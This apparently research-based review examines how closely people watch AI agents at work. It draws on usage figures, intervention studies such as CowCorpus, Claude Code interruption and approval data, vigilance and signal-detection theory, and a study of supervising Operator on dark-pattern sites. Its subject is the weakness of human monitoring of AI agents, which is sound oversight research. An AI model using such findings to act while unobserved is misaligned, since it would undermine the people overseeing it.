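The public figures count users of a whole product and don't show how much of an agent's work those users watched. The Information reported that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users, about 11 percent of the subscribers active at the time, and fell below one million a few months later. In July 2026, OpenAI announced 10 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, combined. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that this isn't the number of agents those people ran. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a usage study of Perplexity's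 browser agent, Comet, which found that people mostly use the agent in knowledge-intensive occupations.

### Four meanings of "watching"

The question is hard to answer partly because "watching" can mean four different things, and the rate can be high for one and low for another.

| Measure | In the grocery order | What would record it |
|---|---|---|
| View opened | The user clicks on the preview | The product's logs |
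| View on screen | The shop's page is visible on a second monitor while the user writes an email | Logs of which windows are visible |
| Eyes on it | The user looks at the page as the agent adds milk | An eye tracker |
| Content understood | The user realizes that it is almond milk | Questions to the user, or a planted error |

The number of views opened is a poor guide to how often people watch when a product shows the page by default. Operator's preview appeared in the chat without a click, and Claude may work in a tab that is already in front of the user. A view can also stay on screen for an hour after the user has turned to something else. To estimate how many errors occur while someone is looking, researchers need to know how often users look at the view. Whether a user then notices an error depends partly on whether they understand what they see.

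People trying to follow an agent can still miss what is on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on a split screen, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight said they switched between the panels and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

Looking at the right panel doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users did not realize anything had gone wrong. Some blamed their own computer's security settings. A log would probably have recorded those minutes as time with the view on screen.

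### Four hundred web tasks

The closest thing to usage data for web agents is a record of when people stepped in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each did 20 tasks with an agent in their own Chrome browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as checking the trade-in value of a video game, and chose the other ten themselves. The agent, CowPilot, ran on GPT-4o and highlighted each action it proposed. The user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

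The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 tasks and over 4,200 actions. Huq and colleagues report that people took 21.6 percent of the actions in the standard tasks and 16.1 percent in the tasks they chose themselves. But their totals of 1,476 human actions and 2,748 agent actions would make the human share 35 percent. The lower figures are more plausible, because people took an average of 1.6 steps per standard task and 0.9 per self-chosen task, which adds up to about 500 human actions. *CowPilot*, an earlier study of the same tool by Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), found that the agent took 84.8 percent of the steps, which leaves about 15 percent for people.

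These are shares of actions, and one takeover can include several clicks, so people stepped in less often than the percentages might suggest. They stepped in to correct mistakes, break the agent out of loops, and deal with drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. Some also discovered preferences by watching. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't realize they cared about the brand until they saw the agent choosing one.

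Huq and colleagues then used an algorithm to sort the CowCorpus participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late in the task they did it, and whether they gave control back. The researchers set the algorithm to produce four groups.

| Pattern | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No typical point | The agent finished nearly everything |
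| Hands-on | Often | Relatively late | User and agent kept alternating |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user consistently gave control back |
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | The user tended to keep control and finish the task |

Huq and colleagues don't report how many people were in each group, so we can't tell from the study what share of users are hands-off. The groups were also small, averaging five of the 20 participants. In the study's data, users in the hands-on group intervened in 37 of 296 steps, those in the takeover group intervened in 11 of 131, and those in the hands-off group never intervened.

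The hands-off users may have followed every click and found nothing worth correcting, or they may have been doing something else in another window. The lack of an intervention is therefore weak evidence that nobody was paying attention, though an intervention is fairly good evidence that someone was.

### Can a model predict when people will step in?

Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would step in or let the agent continue. The models received the history of the task, a screenshot, the page's accessibility tree and the agent's proposed action. The researchers left out the hands-off group because it had no interventions to predict.

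Huq and colleagues' best model, a version of Google's Gemma 27B trained on CowCorpus, was right on 85.3 percent of the 251 test steps. A rule that always predicts "no intervention" would be just as accurate, because users stepped in on only 37 of those steps. The model's reported precision and recall imply that it flagged 16 steps, eight of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

The headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percent is a gain in percentage points over the same models before this training. Untrained Gemma was a low baseline, since it predicted an intervention at almost every step and was right only 23.9 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two worked examples and time to reason, caught 21 of the 37 interventions without any training on CowCorpus, but about 78 percent of its flags were false alarms. The trained Gemma had the best timing score, 0.303 out of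 1, against 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet. This score rewards a flag at the right step and penalizes earlier false alarms more the further they are from that step.

The researchers built their prediction models into an agent that asks for help only when it expects the user to step in. Sixteen people, 12 of them new to the project, tried it and rated it higher than the original group had rated CowPilot. The paper gives the improvement as 26.5 percent in one place and 36.8 percent in another. Users may well prefer an agent that interrupts them less, but their ratings don't measure how many errors they caught.

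### What people do while the agent works

In interviews, people often say they leave the agent alone and check on it later. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15 users of generative AI tools and sessions in which three experts on computer-use agents demonstrated how they worked. Twelve participants moved to other tasks while a tool was running. Some switched back from time to time, and one checked constantly to avoid losing track. Another stayed with ChatGPT for important tasks, and a third read Claude's to-do list before turning to something else. The experts watched computer-use agents on some tasks and left them in the background on others. But most of the participants were describing tools that produce text, images or code, and they may behave differently with an agent that spends their money.

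*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 12 regular AI users. One would give an agent a prompt, do something else and return to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Participants checked more closely when the stakes were high and less so when they were in a hurry.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents every week. Their oversight took four forms: setting limits before the task, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. They talked most about reviewing the result and rarely monitored in real time. When they did look at the agent's logs or reasoning, they mostly skimmed. They were more likely to become suspicious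 because a task was taking unusually long, which a person can notice without reading anything.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had divided their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. If so, people might watch more during long or risky jobs. The study is indirect evidence about live views, because the developers were monitoring logs and code, and tests could catch some of their agents' mistakes afterwards. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the same company as the researchers.

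Some novices in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* wanted only the final output, while others wanted progress updates so that they could supervise the agent. An average rate of watching would hide this difference.

### Interruptions and approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic has much more data, but it comes from its coding agent, Claude Code, so it too is indirect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. Experienced users also let Claude run without any manual approvals more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent by 750 sessions.

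Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for some of the increase. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt Claude to stop it, because they can no longer refuse individual actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can often tell that an agent is slow without following its work. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is better evidence of attention.

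Approval rates are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex. But most of the requests were probably harmless, so a careful reader would also have approved nearly all of them. The rejected plans do show that users often push back when judging a whole approach.

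These approval rates also reflect a way of working that is becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions. In this mode, software rather than the user checks each action. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Users who want to know what it is doing in between have to decide for themselves when to look.

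### Why people watch more in a study

Study participants told to supervise an agent probably watch more than they would at home, because supervising is their job for the session, they usually have nothing else to do, and they know someone is observing them.

A study's procedure can also draw attention to the screen. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, participants spent up to 20 minutes on each task, thinking aloud on a video call. The interviewer periodically asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next, which is hard to answer without looking. *Attune* (2026), a study of people monitoring robots, warns that speaking during the task may have changed participants' gaze patterns.

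CowCorpus was closer to ordinary use because people worked in their own browsers and chose half of the tasks. But CowPilot highlighted each proposed action for the user's approval, and the average task took less than two minutes, so watching to the end took little effort. On the other hand, participants could have watched less than they ordinarily would because they received 50 cents per task, which gave them a reason to hurry, and because few tasks put their own money at risk. On balance, studies like these are more likely to overstate than understate how much people ordinarily watch, though nobody has measured by how much.

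### A study that could settle the rate

A provider could start by logging whether the live view is open while an agent is running, whether its window is visible, and whether the user is typing or clicking somewhere else. The viewing rate should cover all the time agents spend working, including tasks nobody watches, because otherwise it would describe only the people who chose to open the view. The provider could also show the view by default to a random half of users and give the others a link, to measure how much the design affects how often people watch.

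Logs can't show where users look, so some users would have to agree to eye tracking at home for several weeks. Researchers already use webcams to study how people look at interfaces. But according to *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), few studies have examined the quality of individual participants' data, so researchers would first need to compare the webcam with a laboratory eye tracker. The camera would also remind people that they were being observed. To check whether this changed their behavior, researchers could compare the logs of users with and without a camera. If users with a camera kept the live view on screen much longer, their gaze data would overstate how much people normally watch.

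To measure understanding, the researchers could hide the view and ask what the agent had just done. They would have to do this rarely, or people would start watching to pass the test. Asking users how attentive they had been would not be enough. In a second study, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the gaze, actions and self-reports of 36 people using a coding agent. They distinguished between how vigilant people felt, what they did to check the work, and whether those checks were effective. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that had caused no visible failure.

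The researchers should also report which moments people watched. Suppose a grocery order takes five minutes. One user watches only the last 30 seconds, when the agent reviews the basket and pays, and another watches only the first 30 seconds. Both have watched 10 percent of the task, but only the user who watched the end could have seen the wrong milk in the basket just before the agent paid for it.

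## Why does attention fade while watching an agent work?

People who watch for something rare usually get worse at spotting it, often within half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Even without a long watch, people can miss more targets when targets are rare and check a machine less when it usually works. All of this probably applies to someone watching a browser agent that gets nearly every step right, but that is an inference from studies of simpler displays, such as clocks, flashing lights and images of baggage. No published study appears to have measured how detection changes over time in people watching browser agents.

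### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published the first of the resulting experiments in 1948.

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the task. A 6-inch pointer moved one step every second around a plain white surface. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each skip, so about one movement in 100 was a signal. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

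Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. A break restored performance to its starting level.

Mackworth also gave some observers a second thing to attend to. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the message made their performance worse overall, but it improved sharply once the message came. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They knew to expect more signals then, but this made no difference to their performance. If the same holds for people watching agents, a user who knows that the payment page is the risky part won't necessarily be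 more alert when it appears.

Later experiments mostly found the same curve. The National Research Council chapter reports that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, a difference Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner also sharply criticized the research, calling the decline "more presumed than established". Most experimenters had given participants little practice, and few had tested, before the watch began, how well participants could detect the signal.

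In several studies by Adams and colleagues, people who monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours got little or no worse at detecting signals, though they missed many throughout. But when Jerison had people monitor three displays, their performance fell from the first signal onward. The National Research Council chapter calls the effect of complexity "perplexing".

The difficulty of the signal matters too. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, measured how well people could tell two lines apart before a watch. Those who were right 90 percent of the time showed no decline during the watch, those at 75 percent declined sharply, and those at 60 percent declined less sharply.

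### Worn out or bored?

A long-standing question is whether attention fades because watching demands too much of people or too little. Resource depletion theories hold that sustained watching is stressful and demanding, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* explains, and that performance falls as mental resources run down. The understimulation account holds that people disengage from the task and their minds wander because so little happens.

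The best evidence for depletion is that people do worse when they have more to inspect. Jerison and Pickett showed observers a bar of light that moved in pairs of jumps, and a signal was a pair with a longer second jump. Observers caught about 90 percent of signals when five pairs appeared each minute, but 30 percent when the pairs came faster. Reece objected that the number of signals had stayed the same, so at the faster rate each pair was also less likely to be a signal. But the National Research Council chapter cites later experiments that kept the proportion of signals equal and still found worse performance at faster rates.

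Mackworth's telephone message fits understimulation better than depletion, because a short message can hardly restore a depleted resource but can interrupt the monotony. Adams's complex displays also fit, because people with more to do kept performing well for hours. But Loeb and colleagues found that once the task demanded more than a fairly low level of thought, performance got worse and the decline returned. Recovery after a half-hour break fits both accounts, since a break gives people both rest and a change.

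*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research, concludes that no single explanation is enough. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the situation. They also report psychologist Michael Posner's suggestion that fast streams of events make people process the repeated signals less efficiently, while slow streams lower their general alertness. A browser agent can produce both conditions within one task, since it may pause for many seconds and then take several actions almost at once.

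### Missing what rarely appears

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target in simulated airport baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

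Researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and people looking for road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. It differs from Mackworth's result in how long the target stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments usually involve brief signals, whereas a screening image stays until the viewer moves on. In a live view, some errors appear briefly and others stay on screen.

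Part of the effect may come from how people respond in these experiments. They press one key for "present" and another for "absent", and after a long run of trials without a target they may press "absent" too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this habit sometimes explains the effect. The habit would matter less with a live view, where the user doesn't have to press anything when a step looks right and can still react a moment later.

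Mind wandering may explain more. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10 percent of searches for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of the T's rarity on accuracy.

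That conclusion is less secure than the title suggests. For searches that contained a target, the model that best fitted people's accuracy did not include target rarity, even as a cause of mind wandering. If rarity doesn't make minds wander more, mind wandering can't explain why people miss rare targets more often. The study still gives good reason to think that mind wandering causes misses.

### Checking less because the machine works

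A person may also stop checking an automated system because it has been reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they would for someone writing emails while an agent orders groceries. The theory suggests that complacency is less of a concern when the person's only task is to watch.

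Users can be complacent from the start of a session. A user who already trusts the agent because last week's orders went well could stop watching as soon as the task begins. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, AI users adjusted their checking partly according to how confident they were in the AI. Some accounts suggested that people could check less without noticing it at the time. Some users also kept prompting and approving but paid attention only to surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished.

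Checking a reliable system less can be sensible, even though it sounds like complacency. Deciding how much less is difficult, but signal detection theory gives a way to work it out.

### When missing most errors is the best policy

Suppose the user scores each of the agent's steps by how wrong it looks. Errors score higher on average than correct steps, but the scores overlap because some correct steps look odd and some errors look normal. Assume each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is d′, the user's sensitivity. The user intervenes whenever a score is above a criterion, c, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

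The share of errors the user flags (hits) and the share of correct steps the user flags by mistake (false alarms) are then:

Hits = Φ(d′/2 − c)

False alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Raising c lowers both shares, so a user can avoid false alarms only by missing more errors.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. The user should step in when the expected cost of letting the step pass is higher than the expected cost of a needless interruption. This happens when the score is more than β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct step, where

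β = (odds against an error) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

For these two bell curves, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is d′ times the score, so the best criterion is c = (ln β) / d′.

If a user with d′ = 2 watches an agent that gets one step in 200 wrong, the odds against an error are 199 to 1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, ln β is about 5.29 and c is about 2.65, so the user would catch only 5 percent of errors. The table compares this with other cases in which the user is equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones.

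| Steps that are wrong | Cost of a miss | Best c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | Same as a false alarm | 1.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 200 | Same as a false alarm | 2.65 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 100 times a false alarm | 0.34 | 74% | 9% |

The last row is better for catching errors but unpleasant for the user, who would needlessly interrupt the agent about 18 times over 200 steps. That is about 24 needless interruptions for each error caught.

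The table also leaves out the time and effort of watching. Economists use the term "rational inattention" for ignoring information that isn't worth the effort of attending to it. With equal costs and one wrong step in 200, watching with the best criterion lowers the total cost by only about 2 percent compared with never stepping in, so almost any other use of the user's time would be worth more.

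Higher stakes don't automatically change this. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm wastes 10 seconds and a missed error wastes 100 times as much, or about 17 minutes. Watching 200 steps would save the user about nine minutes on average. But at the pace of GPT-6 Astra on the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, those steps take about 20 minutes. An error would have to set the user back by roughly half an hour before constant watching was worth the time. A wrong bank transfer could easily meet that threshold, but a mistake over a carton of almond milk probably wouldn't. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If the agent sends private information to the wrong person, much of the harm falls on someone else, and the user may not have counted it.

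### Do real viewers behave like this?

Real viewers do seem to become less willing to report a signal when signals are rare, but probably less so than would be optimal under the model. Wolfe's participants missed 7 percent of targets when targets were common and 30 percent at 1 percent prevalence. If their criterion was zero when targets were common, the best criterion at 1 percent prevalence would have made them miss about 53 percent, assuming misses and false alarms were equally bad. They may have cared more about misses than about false alarms, or they may have adjusted too little.

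People also respond to the consequences of errors less reliably than the last row of the table requires. Reece describes an experiment by Levine in which the penalties for misses and false alarms changed people's criteria, and later ones by Williges and Guralnick in which payoffs had no significant effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency influenced people's searches more than its reward did when the two conflicted. A user who knows that a wrong payment would be serious may still watch inattentively if such errors seem rare.

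In the model, users can catch fewer errors over time even if they don't tire and their eyesight and concentration stay the same. According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig reanalyzed 30 studies and found that people start out overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. By the table's figures, a new user who expects one step in 20 to be wrong would catch 32 percent of errors, but only 5 percent after learning that the rate is one in 200.

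Researchers have disputed since the 1960s whether sensitivity also falls during a watch. In a 1970s review, Swets found that a stricter criterion explained much or all of the decline in most experiments. But in a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues later argued that such results can be a statistical illusion. If people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can reduce only their hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate agree that this can happen but think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

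Recent work suggests a simpler cause, that people briefly stop paying attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes one study that estimated the causes separately and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies using the same approach found that only the changes in criterion and lapses were robust. The difference between a stricter criterion and a lapse matters for a live view because a user who has become too reluctant to step in may still react to a glaring error, but a user who is looking away won't see it.

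### From a clock face to a browser

Research on agents has so far focused on other questions, such as how people locate and define a computer-use agent's errors (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). To test whether attention fades during a session, researchers could plant comparable errors early and late and see which ones people catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planted errors as a check on human oversight, and suggests looking for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. Shorter reviews alone wouldn't show that attention had faded, because practice also makes people faster.

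Monitoring security cameras may be the closest established case. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists closed-circuit television monitoring among the jobs in which the decrement occurs, along with baggage screening and air traffic control. People in those jobs watch for tens of minutes to hours. An ordinary grocery order may end before much of the classic decline has occurred, while a 15-minute task is long enough for about half of it. Someone who supervises one short task after another could be keeping a long watch without realizing it. Shalev notes that researchers can now make attention deteriorate within minutes, for example by making the task harder, but it is unclear whether this is the same phenomenon.

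Many errors on a web page also stay visible. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detection doesn't decline for signals that remain in view. If the agent adds the wrong milk to the basket, it stays there until the agent pays, so a user whose mind has wandered can still find it. An address that appears briefly during a redirect is much more like a skip of Mackworth's pointer. Fading attention should therefore do the most damage with brief errors, which also leave the user the least time to act.

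In other respects the user's task is harder than Mackworth's. The observers at the clock knew what a signal looked like and where it would appear. An agent's error could be a wrong date, a ticked box or an extra recipient, anywhere on the page, and the user has to compare what they see with a request they may only half remember. In a review from the late 1970s, Parasuraman found that sensitivity declined only when people had to compare each event with a remembered standard and the events came quickly, roughly every 2.5 seconds or less. Many agents have been slower than that. This research suggests that people watching them would become less alert and need stronger evidence before reporting an error, more than they would get worse at telling errors from correct actions. However, the 1995 meta-analysis found losses of sensitivity in slower tasks as well.

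Irregular timing also makes it harder to stay attentive. When events come at regular intervals, people can rest in between and look up when the next one is due. The National Research Council chapter reports that they do worse when the timing is unpredictable, because they have to watch continuously. If an agent thinks for three seconds before one click and 20 before the next, its user can't tell when it is safe to look away.

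On the other hand, a web page has meaning and the user has a stake in it. People may find it easier to follow an agent choosing their hotel than a pointer going around a blank face. Nobody appears to have tested whether that interest slows the decline in attention, and it may not last once the user has watched the agent book a dozen hotels correctly.

The largest difference may be how easily the user can look away. Reece describes Hatfield and Loeb's distinction between "closely coupled" tasks, where people can hardly avoid the signal, and "loosely coupled" ones, where their gaze can wander. In Reece's visual example of close coupling, observers judged the brightness of lights through eyelids that had been taped shut. A live view is very loosely coupled, since the user's email is usually one click away. If the agent is nearly always right, many users will probably turn to other work long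 before half an hour of watching could tire them.

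## What do people catch when they do watch?

People watching an agent catch many of its obvious mistakes, such as choosing the wrong option or repeating a step that doesn't work. They often miss quick actions, and they overlook parts of the page the agent passes by. In the most direct experiment, people fell for fewer manipulative designs when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but much of the reduction was due to the agent. The direct evidence comes mainly from three studies, with 22, 14 and 48 participants.

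### Sixteen websites, each with a trap

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues tested how agents and people cope with dark patterns, which are interface designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, that steer people into choices they did not intend. The researchers built 16 websites in the style of services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, and put one dark pattern in each. One task was to buy a pack of paper towels from a shop that added an extra product to the cart during checkout.

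In the first phase, six agents tried the tasks by themselves. In the second, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and another eight while supervising Operator, which had done best in the first phase. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and of the two conditions. They did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

Participants in the supervised tasks watched a recording of Operator, not a live agent, with its written plan beside the video. They could pause the video at any time. Letting it play counted as approving Operator's actions, and skipping the task counted as disagreeing.

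The table gives the share of participants who avoided each dark pattern, along with what Operator did by itself in the first phase.

| Dark pattern | On the test site | Working alone | Supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
| Trick question | Consent box with confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
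| Forced disclosure | Subscribing means sharing personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Hidden information | Data-sharing clause deep in a terms box | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |
| Forced registration | Sign-up form blocks a comment | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Hiding information | Extra product added to the cart | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided |
| Bait and switch | Ads that look like search results | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
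| Nagging | Repeated pop-up asking for location | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Emotional manipulation | Feel-good slogan on a product | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Visual emphasis | Premium plan made to stand out | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Scarcity | "Only 2 items left in stock" | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Social proof | "300+ bought in past month" | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided |
| Added steps | Many screens to cancel a membership | 100% | 100% | Avoided |
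| Choice overload | Privacy setting buried among many others | 100% | 100% | Avoided |
| Urgency | Countdown timer on a product | 100% | 100% | Avoided |
| Shaming | Guilt-inducing button for canceling | 100% | 100% | Avoided |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates they report improved in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the pattern in both conditions, and in the remaining two, the supervisors did worse.

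These percentages come from small groups. Each pattern had 22 attempts, split roughly evenly between the conditions, so one person can change a rate by eight to ten points. The fall for forced registration, from 40 to 25 percent, probably means a drop from four people out of ten to three out of 12. The largest gain, for bad defaults, looks like a rise from four out of 12 to eight out of ten. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4 percent of the time. That would be weak evidence even if the study had tested only one pattern, and it tested 16.

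The total is more convincing. The percentages imply that participants fell for the pattern in 49 of 176 attempts when working alone and 28 of 176 when supervising, so something about the supervised condition probably helped.

### How much of the gain came from watching?

The experiment compares a person working alone with a person and Operator together, so it can't show by itself what the person added. That would require comparing Operator with and without a viewer. The first phase offers a rough substitute, because Operator did the same 16 tasks unsupervised. It fell for none of the patterns, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user in the other five.

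Splitting the second phase along those lines gives the following counts, again worked out from the published percentages.

| Tasks | Fell for it, working alone | Fell for it, supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 in which Operator avoided the pattern by itself | 12 of 121 | 2 of 121 |
| The 5 in which Operator stopped to ask | 37 of 55 | 26 of 55 |
| All 16 | 49 of 176 | 28 of 176 |

Supervised attempts had 21 fewer failures, and ten of those came from tasks that Operator could handle without a viewer. In these tasks, the people watching had almost nothing to correct and could only make the result worse, as at least one of them apparently did. Among the reasons for failure, Tang and colleagues list a participant disagreeing with the agent and relying on popularity cues, which would fit the single failure in the social proof task.

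In the other five tasks, the agent stopped to ask before it had avoided the pattern, so the user had a real decision to make. But the question itself may have helped more than watching did. According to Tang and colleagues, participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly prompted them, for example before placing an order. Between prompts, they mostly accepted what it did unless something unexpected happened. A confirmation request could have the same effect on a user who had not been watching until it arrived. Even in these five tasks, supervisors fell for the pattern in almost half of their attempts.

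The viewers may deserve more credit, because Operator's first-phase record is a single result for each task, and an agent can avoid a dark pattern by luck. None of the six agents explicitly recognized more than six of the 16 patterns. An agent running on GPT-4o, for instance, avoided the product with the emotional slogan because it picked the first item with a reasonable price. It would have picked that item even if the shop had put the slogan on it.

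Viewers might also help more when the agent is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, run through the open-source framework Browser Use, each fell for six of the patterns. In the paper-towel task, Claude noticed the duplicate item in the cart and went to checkout anyway. Seven in ten people working alone avoided that trap, so someone watching Claude would have had a good chance of catching it. Tang and colleagues chose Operator so that participants would not merely be correcting a poor agent, but this also meant participants had fewer mistakes to correct.

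### Stopping the task counted as success

A participant who skipped a task usually got credit for avoiding its dark pattern. The researchers reasoned that people often abandon a website that frustrates them, and that leaving successfully avoids manipulation. This scoring is a fair measure of whether the dark pattern worked, but a generous measure of oversight, because the viewer may have stopped the agent for an unrelated reason and the task remains undone.

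Tang and colleagues say that participants often avoided dark patterns they had not identified, because they ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. The researchers also sorted participants' explanations for their successes. In 17 cases, the participant had not noticed the dark pattern because of the pace or the limits of the screen. In 20, the agent's choice matched what the participant wanted. In only nine cases, the participant disagreed with the agent's choice and wanted to correct it, which is the explanation one would hope for from a supervisor.

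Every test site contained a dark pattern, so the study also can't show how often people stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. A nervous viewer who skipped nearly everything would have scored very well, but the same habit at home would often keep the agent from finishing useful tasks, such as buying groceries. To separate good judgment from caution, the researchers would have needed some websites without dark patterns, where stopping the agent would be a mistake.

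The scoring is strict in three tasks. Skipping was the only way to avoid forced disclosure, forced registration and the hidden clause, the three patterns that supervisors handled worst. In the registration task, the user wanted to comment under a video and the site required an account first. One participant working alone explained that some websites require login details before anyone can post. Someone who finds that requirement reasonable may have seen everything on the screen and deliberately chosen to register, but the study still counts that as a failure. The low rates in these tasks therefore partly reflect what people were willing to accept.

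### Following the agent instead of reading the page

People avoided more dark patterns when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they apparently noticed fewer. Asked after each task, they said they had not noticed a dark pattern 66 percent of the time when supervising and 59 percent when working alone. They also rated the designs as less deceptive when supervising. These responses are weaker evidence than the interviews, because a difference of seven percentage points could easily be chance with 176 attempts in each condition, and an agent that avoids a dark pattern gives the viewer less reason to notice it.

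Four participants admitted that they had looked only at the item the agent selected, and so missed the slogans and stock warnings on other products. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. Another said the agent had clicked one product and "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling, in which users focus on the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page.

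The narrowing can hide ordinary mistakes as well as manipulation. One participant accepted the trash bags that Operator chose, then later looked at the website again and realized they might be a smaller size. Shoppers normally compare a few packs before choosing, but someone watching an agent sees the choice already made and has to think of the alternatives without having looked at them. If the grocery agent picks a carton of milk that costs twice as much as the one below it, the viewer may see milk go into the basket and be satisfied.

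The screen layout added to the difficulty. Eight participants switched between the plan and the actions and often missed a step, while some others relied on the plan alone. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent was doing what it did. One saw Operator choose a product and assumed, without being sure, that it was the cheapest. Guessing at the agent's reasons leaves less time to look for problems such as a pre-ticked box.

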